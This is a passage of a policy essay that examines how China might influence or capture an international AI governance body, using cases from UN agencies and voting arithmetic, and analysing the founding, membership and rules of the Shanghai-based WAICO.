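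Democracies have faults too. Basu notes that India and Indonesia have used internet shutdowns, content blocking or surveillance to control information, and that the United States has left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city settled and changed its rules. Uyghurs whom the platform flagged had no such remedy, and far more people were detained in Xinjiang.

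Those differences show that governments are not all equally bad, but they don't explain how democracies choose their partners. If persecution on a huge scale disqualifies a government, democracies should state the threshold and apply it to friendly governments too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Basu quotes it, aims to counter "Chinese influence in international governance bodies". That is a strategic goal, and it would remain one even if China stopped persecuting people. Washington may have good strategic reasons for it, but presenting them as a matter of values makes it harder to persuade governments in Africa and Asia, many of which would fail the same test.

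## Could China take control of the body?

American officials already worry about Chinese control of organisations in which China has one vote among 193. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, lawmakers and senior Trump administration officials warned that Beijing was using the United Nations to advance its strategic, military and technological interests (IANS, *China's growing UN clout alarms US lawmakers*, 2026). But every government uses the UN to advance its interests, so China's doing so is not enough reason to keep it out of an AI body.

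### What counts as capture

*State capture* (2025), by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, defines a state's captors as people or groups with so much influence over its institutions that public power serves their private interests at the public's expense. In an international organisation, the captor is a member state that steers the organisation's work to serve its own ends, against the organisation's stated purpose.

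If China persuades most members of an AI body to adopt a good safety test written by a Shanghai laboratory, that is ordinary influence, even though Chinese developers will find the test easier to pass than others will. If Chinese officials arrange for inspectors to visit California every month and never visit Hangzhou, they have captured the body. If they only stop the inspectors from going anywhere, perhaps by refusing to approve a budget, they are obstructing it. Obstruction can ruin an organisation, but it doesn't let the obstructing state use the organisation's staff and reputation.

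A state can also capture an organisation on a single subject without controlling the rest of its work. China has probably done this at the World Health Organization (WHO) over Taiwan. Taiwan attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, under a president who got on with Beijing. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president who didn't. China's defenders point out that UN resolutions from the early 1970s recognise Beijing as China's only representative, and that most members accept this. But those resolutions were just as valid in 2009. Beijing's opinion of Taiwan's government had changed, and that has nothing to do with the WHO's purpose of protecting the health of all peoples.

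### Control without many votes

The best-studied case of one state controlling an international organisation is the United States' influence over the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) uses the IMF's archives and lending records to explain how the United States exerts this control with only about 17 per cent of the votes. Stone argues that the formal rules apply in ordinary times, but the leading state uses informal power when the stakes are high. The IMF has a weak executive board and a strong management, so American officials can go to the management directly. If Stone is right, the IMF should make exceptions to its rules when a country that matters to the United States needs money urgently.

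Other members put up with this because they need the United States to take part, and it could often act alone or through another forum. Stone adds that an organisation that follows American wishes too closely loses its legitimacy, as the IMF largely has in the developing world.

The United States has put similar pressure on an arms inspectorate. In 2002 it sought to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which could have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget and threatened to stop paying. Members voted to dismiss Bustani by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

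China would have informal power in an AI body too, whatever its share of the votes. The other members would want its laboratories inside the body, and it could threaten to rely on its own models and its organisation in Shanghai instead. But the United States could make the same kind of threat, and it has far more computing power. Stone finds that where no single member dominates, a few major members negotiate and share the informal influence. China would therefore find it much easier to capture a body that the United States had left.

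### Posts and staff

The most visible way to gain control is to fill the top job. The head of an organisation usually proposes the budget, appoints senior staff and decides which problems reach the members' agenda. A government that has placed one of its nationals in the post can ask for favours, and the office-holder may need that government's support to get the next job. Fung and Lam (2021), in *Staffing the United Nations*, report that Chinese elites see international civil service posts, especially executive ones, as a source of influence.

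In 2020 Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies (Feltman, 2020, *China's expanding influence at the United Nations*). They ran the agencies for food, telecommunications, civil aviation and industrial development. By the end of 2022 only the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) still had a Chinese head.

Qu Dongyu, formerly a vice minister of agriculture, won that job in June 2019 with 108 of 191 votes. A French candidate got 71 and a Georgian 12. *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations* (Lam and Fung, 2021) collects the allegations about the campaign. China reportedly cancelled $78 million of Cameroon's debt to get the country to withdraw its candidate, threatened to block exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, and told supporters to photograph their ballots.

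These reports, if true, show that China won the post by ugly methods, but not what it did with the post afterwards. Foot and Haug write in *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics* that the available evidence suggests Qu coordinates closely with Beijing. Qu also approves the FAO's senior appointments and helps choose the head of the World Food Programme. When that job came up in 2023, Qu and the UN secretary-general chose Cindy McCain, an American, as Washington wanted. China appears to have strong influence over the FAO, and it is reasonable to suspect more than that.

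Zhao Houlin led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets telecoms standards and coordinates radio frequencies, from 2015 to 2022. He celebrated the rise of Chinese telecoms companies and publicly defended Huawei against American accusations. An international official should be more impartial, but the union's members kept control of its standards. China and its rivals both have plenty of influence there. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded Zhao and won a second term in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The same conference re-elected China to the union's 48-member council, as Xinhua's *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026) reported, and a Chinese engineer is due to chair its Radio Regulations Board in 2027.

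A small but clear case of capture involved Wu Hongbo, who ran the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs from 2012 to 2017. In April 2017, UN guards removed Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist, from a forum on indigenous peoples at its New York headquarters. Wu later told Chinese state television that he had ordered the removal, and that on sovereignty and security a Chinese international civil servant would "undoubtedly defend our country's interests". The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. In 2018, American and German diplomats objected when officials tried to keep Isa out again, and he got in.

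China had less success at Interpol, the international police organisation. Its members elected Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice minister of public security, president in November 2016, and human rights groups feared that China would use Interpol to hunt dissidents abroad. But the president's role is limited, since a secretary general runs the organisation day to day. In February 2018, while Meng was president, Interpol deleted the wanted notice that China had obtained against Dolkun Isa. That September Meng flew to China and disappeared. Interpol received his resignation in October, and in January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery.

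Meng's case shows how much power Beijing has over its nationals in international posts, though it gained little from his. Governments choosing the head of an AI inspectorate would surely remember the case. The global health expert Mukesh Kapila cited such dangers in 2023, when the Chinese health official Song Li was running for a regional WHO post. *China Has Nominated Candidate For WHO Director General Whose Name Remains Undisclosed* (Fletcher, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese office-holders "often remain under obligation to their own authorities". Song lost the regional election, but in October 2026 China nominated her to lead the whole WHO. *China Confirms Song Li's WHO Leadership Bid* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) quotes a leading health lawyer, Lawrence Gostin, who sees no global appetite for a Chinese candidate after Covid-19.

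China also lost the election most like one to lead an AI body. In March 2020 Wang Binying, a deputy head of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), ran for its top job. A former WIPO official quoted by Lam and Fung said that whoever holds the job has "plenary authority over thousands of confidential patent applications". The head of an AI inspectorate might have similar authority over test results and training records. The United States campaigned hard against Wang, and Daren Tang of Singapore won by 55 votes to 28.

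At lower levels, China has fewer UN staff than its size would justify. Lam and Fung (2024), in *Personnel power shift*, describe China's efforts to prepare candidates for entry-level jobs, which are hard to get. Foot and Haug say these efforts have had limited success so far. A new AI body would be easier to enter because it would have no existing staff, and China has many qualified engineers.

### Money

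Members of UN organisations pay compulsory dues and can add voluntary gifts. An agency decides how to spend its core funding, which is money given for its general purposes. Donors decide what earmarked money is spent on, so they can steer an agency's work by paying for some projects and not others. Staff who come to depend on those projects for their salaries may start to anticipate the donor's wishes.

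China gave only $40.5 million in core funding to the UN system in 2023, according to Foot and Haug, while the United States gave $639 million. China's contributions go mainly to tightly earmarked trust funds, in which its diplomats and Chinese UN staff keep close control of the projects. The UN agency handles the administration, and the projects carry its name.

Western governments also earmark most of their gifts, and the amounts are much larger. Nor does China's money always buy favorable treatment. China raised its voluntary funding for the UN human rights office from $100,000 in 2017 to $800,000 a year from 2018, mostly for work on development as a human right. In August 2022 the office still published a damning report on Xinjiang over strong Chinese objections, minutes before the high commissioner's term ended. The following year China increased its funding to $4 million, which is still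 too little for the office to depend on.

Compulsory dues may give China more leverage as the United States withdraws. Sassmannshausen reports that China has become the largest state contributor of these dues to the WHO, while the United States owes $281 million and may lose its vote. A large contributor can also cause trouble by paying late. China should have paid its 2024 UN dues in January but paid them on 27 December. Foot and Haug don't say that China delayed payment to win concessions, but if it did this to an AI body with a payroll of expensive engineers, the body would find it hard to refuse.

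### Votes of states that need Chinese money

China's trade and loans can win it votes as well as goodwill. A government that owes money to Chinese banks may decide that arguing with China about the Uyghurs isn't worth the risk. Chinese diplomats may not need to threaten anyone, which makes this kind of pressure hard to prove.

The best-known example is the Human Rights Council's refusal in October 2022 to debate the Xinjiang report. Nineteen members voted against the debate, 17 voted for it and 11 abstained. If three of the abstainers had voted for it, the debate would have gone ahead. Several of the states that sided with China had borrowed heavily from it, among them Pakistan, Cameroon and Senegal. But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich and have close military ties with Washington, also voted against the debate. Many governments dislike the Council singling out a country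 because they might be next. China succeeded in blocking the debate, but it didn't get the Council to do anything for it.

Statistical studies find a connection between Chinese aid and UN votes. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), Axel Dreher and colleagues found that African countries that voted with China in the UN General Assembly received more Chinese aid. This could mean that aid buys votes, that China rewards countries that already support it, or both. American aid follows a similar pattern. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a developing country's aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent when the country held one of the rotating seats on the Security Council.

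Countries that vote with China also seem to win more UN posts. Lam and Fung's working paper on China's influence covers 2010 to 2019 and about 1,250 named posts a year, including chairs, judges and independent experts. In one of their models, a country that moved three standard deviations closer to China's voting record held 17 per cent more posts. That is a very large change in voting for a modest gain, since a country with eight posts would have nine or ten. When Lam and Fung repeated the analysis with other countries in China's place, they rarely found a significant effect. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects developing countries voting alike, but something other than China's support may still explain the extra posts.

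### Drafting

Most delegates first see a text after someone else has drafted it. They can object to only a few of its clauses, so much of the first draft usually survives. Technical standards are especially open to this kind of influence because companies write many of the proposals and can afford to send engineers to every meeting. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the ITU. Many African governments adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the experts to write their own.

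Chinese diplomats have also worked hard to get their government's vocabulary into UN documents. Lam and Fung compared the annual reports of 54 UN departments and agencies with Chinese official texts. Where a department's leaders came from countries that voted one standard deviation closer to China, its reports used phrases such as "win-win" and "community of common destiny" about 23 per cent more often. Words to which Lam and Fung think China gives a special meaning appeared 24 per cent more often. But these include "people", "development" and "cooperation", which an agency for poor countries would use without any Chinese influence.

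Even a real change in vocabulary may not last. In March 2017 the Security Council adopted a resolution on Afghanistan that included praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building roads, ports and railways abroad. American diplomats later came to see this as promotion and objected, and by September 2019 the phrase was gone. China had influenced the wording, but other members could undo that once they cared enough to read the text closely. A definition of "unsafe model" would be harder to change after dozens of countries had put it into law.

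Delegates can also use procedure to keep critics out. *China's efforts to block civil society access to the United Nations*, by the Geneva human rights organisation ISHR, recommends that the UN distinguish clearly between independent groups and those that governments organise. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found in 2025 that more than half of the Chinese groups with UN accreditation had close ties to the government or the Party. An AI body that took evidence from outside experts could have the same problem, and a lobby group funded by an American AI company would be no more independent.

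### The host's power

The state that hosts an organisation's headquarters controls who can enter the country to reach it. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused a visa to Mahmoud Abbas, who had to speak by video. A host also supplies many of the local staff and usually the telephone lines. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union both denied it.

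The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016, is a good test of what China does as a host, because China also has the most votes and has supplied both of the bank's presidents. Major decisions, such as choosing a president, raising capital or changing the founding agreement, need at least 75 per cent of the votes. China has about 26.5 per cent, so it can block any of them on its own. The United States has the same kind of veto at the IMF, where its share of the votes is smaller but the threshold is 85 per cent. Neither veto covers ordinary loans, which need only a simple majority.

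The bank's lending suggests that China does not control it. India, China's regional rival, has been the bank's largest borrower. In June 2020 the bank approved a $750 million loan to India in the same week that Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on their border. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank suspended its business with Russia and Belarus, although Russia is its third-largest shareholder and a close partner of China.

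There is, however, some evidence that China controls the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Bob Pickard, the bank's Canadian head of communications, resigned in June 2023 and said that Communist Party members dominated it from within. Canada froze its dealings with the bank. An internal review found no evidence for the claim, but the bank was investigating itself. China clearly has great influence in the AIIB, and may have more than outsiders can see. China has also had good reasons to restrain itself, since the bank needs cheap credit from international markets and many of its members are American allies. An AI body funded directly by the Chinese government would not need to please bond investors.

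### Counting the votes

Suppose an AI body has 100 members, each with one vote, and 30 of them always follow the same leader. If everyone votes, the leader needs these numbers from the other 70:

| The leader's aim | Votes needed | Votes from the other 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a decision by simple majority | 51 | 21 |
| Pass a decision by two-thirds | 67 | 37 |
| Block a decision that needs a simple majority | 50 | 20 |
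| Block a decision that needs two-thirds | 34 | 4 |

Under a two-thirds rule, the leader must win over more than half of the uncommitted members to take control, which is difficult, but needs only four of them to block everyone else. Rules that prevent a takeover therefore make obstruction easier. Unanimity is the extreme case, because it stops any member from imposing a decision by letting every member veto it.

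In the WIPO election, Tang won with 55 of 83 votes, one short of a two-thirds majority. If the rules had required two-thirds, the 28 votes for Wang, China's candidate, would have been just enough to block Tang, but far too few to elect Wang.

China has used a veto in this way. In 1981 it vetoed a third term for the UN secretary-general, Kurt Waldheim, 16 times because it wanted someone from the developing world. The United States kept vetoing China's preferred candidate, a Tanzanian, so the job went to a Peruvian, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. China's veto still matters in the current race for secretary-general. Al-Monitor's *Grynspan or Nusseibeh* (2026) reported in December that a straw poll suggested Beijing might have softened its opposition to the candidate from the United Arab Emirates.

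Attendance can affect the result as much as persuasion does. If decisions need a majority of the votes cast, and all 30 followers turn up but only 40 of the other 70 members do, a majority is 36 votes and the leader needs six more. Blocking a two-thirds decision would take only 24 votes, so the bloc could do it without help. Governments that are short of diplomats will miss a lot of votes, and a government that has left the organisation can't vote at all. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies.

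### Does a clear philosophy give China an advantage?

A government with a settled doctrine knows how to respond to almost any clause. Its delegate can see at once that "human oversight" is acceptable but "independent oversight" is not, and can quickly propose a replacement. Delegates from a divided coalition have to consult one another first, and may give way on a clause that seems minor.

Simple arithmetic supports the argument. If each of the other 70 members votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, about 35 will side with the same bloc of 30. The bloc needs only 21 of them for a simple majority, so it will win almost every vote. If each has only a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, the bloc still wins slightly more than half the time, but at 20 per cent it wins only about three votes in a hundred. Reliable suspicion of the bloc is enough to bring support that low, even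 if its opponents have no philosophy of their own. Real governments vote in groups and trade favours, so the bloc's success rate would fall less sharply in practice.

Suspicion of China's wording has grown at the Human Rights Council. In March 2018 China proposed a resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights. It passed by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions and only the United States against. An American diplomat quoted by Lam and Fung called such phrases "feel good" language meant to benefit autocratic states. The United States left the Council that June. When China brought back a similar resolution in June 2020, it passed by only 23 votes to 16. European governments and others had learned what the phrase was for and organised against it without American help, but they could not block the resolution.

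China lost an argument about the design of the internet. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed at the ITU that engineers develop "New IP", a replacement for the basic rules by which computers exchange data. Critics feared it would help governments control who could connect. China had a clear doctrine, well-prepared engineers and a Chinese secretary-general at the ITU, which is about as favourable a position as it could hope for in an AI body. European governments and internet engineers saw that the proposal fitted China's known views on state control and opposed it. By the end of 2020 the ITU's study groups had declined to take it up.

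Qu would have won the 2019 FAO election even if his opponents' votes had all gone to one candidate. The French candidate, backed by the European Union, and the Georgian, backed by the United States, received 83 votes between them, 25 fewer than Qu. A united campaign might still have won over some of Qu's supporters, as the campaign against Wang probably won over some of Wang's at WIPO nine months later. These results seem to depend more on how hard governments campaign, and whether they take part at all, than on their philosophy. The Lowy Institute (2022), an Australian think tank, concluded from UN data on money, staff, votes and language that China's efforts to shape the UN had met with "mixed success".

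China's doctrine may also be less settled than it looks. China advocates the equality of sovereign states, but Foot and Haug point out that it wants to keep its special privileges on the Security Council. As it pays more towards the UN budget, it also becomes less keen on the increases that its developing-country allies want. The doctrine also gives Chinese delegates no guidance on many of the questions an AI body would spend its time on, such as how many attempts a model should get at a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

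China's doctrine also makes some kinds of capture less attractive. Its diplomats have told developing countries for decades that international bodies should not interfere in a state's internal affairs. They could hardly use an AI body to send intrusive inspectors into Kenya or Brazil without losing the developing-country votes they rely on. In *Authoritarian International Law?*, Ginsburg (2020) finds that authoritarian governments prefer looser cooperation, negotiated settlements and rules that help regimes survive. Foot and Haug expect greater Chinese influence at the UN to give governments tighter control and UN officials less freedom to act.

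China is therefore more likely to keep an AI body weak than to turn a strong one against its rivals. A weak body would still be a serious problem, because inspectors who can't act are no use against a dangerous training run. China might not be alone in weakening it. Foot and Haug see partial agreement between Trump and Xi that governments rather than independent international officials should be in charge. The United States also has military data centres that it doesn't want foreigners to enter. If a Chinese delegate proposed that inspectors ask the host government's permission before every visit, the American delegate might well support the proposal.

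## What does the Shanghai organisation show about a body with China at its centre?

China designed WAICO without bargaining with Washington, so the organisation is fairly good evidence of what Beijing wants from an international AI body. It is much weaker evidence of how China would behave in a body founded jointly with the United States, where rivals could outvote it or ask to see its laboratories. Chinese officials were still setting WAICO up in November 2026, so it has almost no record, and nearly everything that supporters and critics say about its conduct is a forecast.

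### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in South Korea. Preparations sped up after China and Zambia campaigned at the UN for more AI training in poorer countries, Caixin Global reports. By June 2026 the Chinese government was presenting the project as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the digital divide, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

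Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi announced the new organisation the next day, in his first in-person speech at the conference. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, and by 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

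The signed agreement takes effect only after three countries have ratified it. China became the first when its legislature voted on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. At that point WAICO had a headquarters city and 38 founding members but did not yet legally exist.

WAICO's first task had also changed. Ma had put guidelines first in 2025, but a Chinese state television report of July 2026 put capacity building first, followed by matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, then supporting the UN. At the same conference, the Chinese government published its own plans for AI ethics and governance and an initiative on how AI agents from different makers should connect and trust each other. China may have decided to write the guidelines itself and offer them to WAICO later, or it may have found that the governments it was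 courting cared more about training.

### What the members agreed to

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has analysed the agreement article by article (2026). Any state may apply, whatever its political system, but the Council must approve applications. The Council makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, encouraging open-source work, and aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would let it inspect a laboratory, test a model before release or punish a member.

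The Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of the members attend the session. Members first try to reach consensus. If they disagree "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and China has no special veto.

The Council will set each member's annual dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. A country in that agency's top class pays 50 units, while one of the least developed countries can pay half a unit. If China took the top class and the other 37 members averaged three units each, China would pay about 31 per cent of all dues. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gifts don't distort WAICO's purposes. A member can leave after giving a year's notice.

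Much remains undecided, including the detailed rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the powers of the Council's chair. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC, which follows Chinese standard-setting for European standards bodies, published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Magliveras doesn't discuss how members would choose the head of the Secretariat or amend the agreement. The amendment rule determines how easily a majority could later give a training platform the powers of a regulator.

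Magliveras thinks that WAICO might one day produce binding rules without a new treaty, and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them. Binding rules seem unlikely for now. The state television report said membership would not place unnecessary constraints on governments' AI development or affect their cooperation with third parties. Governments that joined on those terms would not expect a binding limit on their data centres.

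### Who joined

SESEC lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By UN figures, the members have closer to 40 per cent of the world's population, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

The 37 signatories include several of China's and Russia's close partners, among them Belarus, Cuba and Iran, but also large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. No rich Western country signed. The conference drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of those represented did not sign. Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but Thailand did not sign. Neither did Nigeria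 and Bangladesh, which together have about 400 million people, nor the United Arab Emirates, which had already joined the US-led Pax Silica.

India is the only founding member of BRICS to stay out of WAICO. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, in India's World, attributes this to India's poor relations with Beijing and its fear of Chinese influence over critical technology. But Indian companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which industry executives say can cut the cost of running AI by about 90 per cent. So even without joining, India gets one of the main things that China offers WAICO's members.

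Georgia and Serbia joined the Shanghai organisation, WAICO, without giving up their Western commitments on AI. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Serbia also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD's principles.

### Why a poor country might sign

Most developing countries lack the chips, data and engineers to train a frontier model. They attend G7 summits only as guests, if at all, and American controls like those of June 2026 could cut off their access to the strongest models. China's offer looks better by comparison, because WAICO gives a small state a vote equal to China's at a low price and lets it keep its other partnerships.

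Chinese leaders present this as a matter of justice. Xi said in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he criticised governments for defining national security too broadly. A November commentary in the state-run Economic Daily complained that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance while the technology advances quickly. This is a fair complaint about the G7 but a less persuasive case for WAICO, since China is the only member with developers near the frontier. A Zambian government that worries about depending on three companies in California could end up depending on five in Beijing and Hangzhou.

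The members' own reasons are more practical. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. He also praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

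Xi promised to set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and to provide a Chinese weather-warning system, Mazu, to 30 countries. An accurate flood warning is very valuable to a farmer in Mozambique, whatever Beijing's motives. The 5,000 training places come to only 1,000 a year, or about eight for each developing country if China shares them out evenly.

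China also offered the places to developing countries in general, so a government may not need to join WAICO to get them. Anyone can also download an open-weight model. In the last week of June 2026, before WAICO existed, customers of OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, used Chinese models to process 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), 78 per cent more than they processed with American ones. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good price, so the figure exaggerates China's share of all AI use, but it shows that cheap Chinese models spread without a treaty.

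Membership adds a vote on how WAICO spends its money, and probably some goodwill in Beijing. The vote has limited value because it gives Kenya a say over a training programme in Shanghai, but little over DeepSeek's next model and none over OpenAI's.

The main risk is dependence on Chinese products. India's World warns that a country's developers, technical standards and regulations can come to be based on them, and that this dependence may outlast any diplomatic agreement. Sameer Patil, an Indian analyst quoted there, fears that a foreign supplier, American or Chinese, could cut off access overnight. Open weights reduce that danger but don't remove it, because a ministry will want the next version and may be running the current one in a Chinese company's data centre.

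Signing still looks like a reasonable choice for a small, poor state with few alternatives, because it gains and gives up only a little and can leave in a year. India has a large software industry and a disputed border with China, so it has more to lose from dependence and a better chance of building its own models. But its government spent only ₹3.79 billion of the ₹20 billion it had set aside for AI in the year to March 2026, so that chance is not yet very good.

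### The secretary-general's endorsement

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative on AI governance. This was a diplomatic success for China, which wants people to see WAICO as supporting the UN rather than competing with it.

The endorsement has limits. WAICO is outside the UN system, and a secretary-general's speech doesn't bind member states. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may be less supportive. The UN also has its own plans for capacity building, through a network of more than 20 countries, including China, and a proposed fund for AI development. According to Caixin Global, Guterres used the speech to ask for mutually recognised standards, based on international law, for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. WAICO doesn't yet provide such standards.

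Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Chinese officials can use this to criticise the G7, but others could apply it to the Shanghai organisation, since one country proposed it, hosts it and may largely pay for it.

### What the critics expect

In August the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank in Bratislava, published several experts' views in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). One of the experts, Michael Caster, works on China for ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression. He argues that WAICO will make state control of information look normal. It could do so by training officials, setting standards and building networks, and its members could then promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums. He calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for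 Europe.

The agreement provides some support for this. According to SESEC, it commits WAICO to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and governments can use a clause this general to defend censorship. Belarus and Iran were censoring the internet long before WAICO existed, so Caster's argument matters more for countries such as Kenya, Senegal and Brazil, where courts and newspapers can still stop a government from copying Chinese methods. The best evidence would be the content of the training courses, but there is none yet. Caster also describes China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective so far.

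Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks WAICO is more a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries than a body for writing norms, as many people have misread it. It could still give China more partners, a group of states that support its positions at the UN, and new openings for its AI products. Norms might then spread with the infrastructure and the models, without anyone negotiating them. The group is still fairly small, with 38 states and about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly.

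Technical standards could matter more. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising standards first among WAICO's functions. If Kazakhstan and Tanzania adopt a Chinese standard for connecting AI agents, Chinese products will work there immediately and American ones may need changes. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether WAICO's members will follow Chinese-led standards in practice.

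China may not earn much from WAICO's matching service. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, points out that a company can't charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download, and that fierce competition is already reducing Chinese developers' profits. Any profits would probably have to come from chips, data centres and installation, but China is short of advanced chips itself, which limits how many it can export.

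These readings are reasonably compatible, because a forum with little power over anyone's frontier models can still be useful for selling mobile networks and cloud services and for winning friends. The evidence so far seems to me to best support the worry about weakness.

 

WAICO's stated priorities and known functions don't include the jobs that make people want a global AI body, such as checking frontier models before release or collecting accident reports. At the Shanghai conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a panel that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first need a chance to benefit from the technology. Putting benefits first is sensible for Mongolia, but it does little to address dangerous training runs in China and nothing to address those in the United States.

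WAICO could still improve safety through its members' buying power. Blablová cites studies which found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (that is, to get past their safeguards with prompts) than comparable Western ones. WAICO's members are customers for those models, and if 37 governments asked Chinese developers for safety test results before installing their products, the developers would have a commercial reason to provide them. So far there is no sign that any member has asked.

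### How much control would China have?

The voting rules are better than critics might expect. China can't block major decisions alone, as it can at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It would need allies, and how many depends on how many members have ratified and how many turn up:

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes to pass a decision at minimum attendance | Votes to pass a decision if all attend |
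|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that everyone present votes. Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. But 13 is less than two-thirds of 20, and one vote could carry a decision between two members only if the other member abstained and abstentions didn't count.

With all 38 members present, China would need 25 others to pass a decision and 12 to block one. It could probably find 12 on most subjects, but to find 25 it would have to persuade some governments that have no special loyalty to Beijing.

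Debt could make it easier for China to persuade some countries. Laos, Pakistan and Zambia all owe it large sums, and deciding by consensus may increase the pressure on them, because a delegate who wants to block a decision has to object in front of the Chinese delegation. That takes more courage than voting no in a secret ballot. The rules of procedure could provide for secret votes, at least on appointments.

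The agreement offers some protection against China dominating the senior posts. The Council elects its chair at an annual session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", which should make it awkward for China to keep the chair for long. But the head of the Secretariat will probably matter more than the chair. If that job goes to a Chinese official on secondment from a ministry, having a chair from another country will do little to offset it.

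Donations are a more open route to influence. The Council has to approve outside gifts, but few poor governments would vote against free training or computing power from Alibaba or Huawei. Gifts must also not distort WAICO's purposes, but those purposes are so broad that this condition offers little protection. A donor who paid for courses on Chinese cloud software could plausibly say the courses made AI more accessible.

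The agreement does even less to stop China from dominating the drafting. The Council can set up working groups, and China has far more AI engineers to send to them than all the other members combined. The Chinese government also has finished texts ready. According to SESEC, the Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC mentions no similar place for human rights groups or independent researchers, who could point out what a clause would mean in practice, as European engineers did with Huawei's proposal for a new internet.

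The headquarters will be in Shanghai permanently, so critics of the Chinese government would need Chinese visas to attend a meeting there. Kazakhstan's proposed regional office would spread the staff out a little, but China would still control access to the headquarters.

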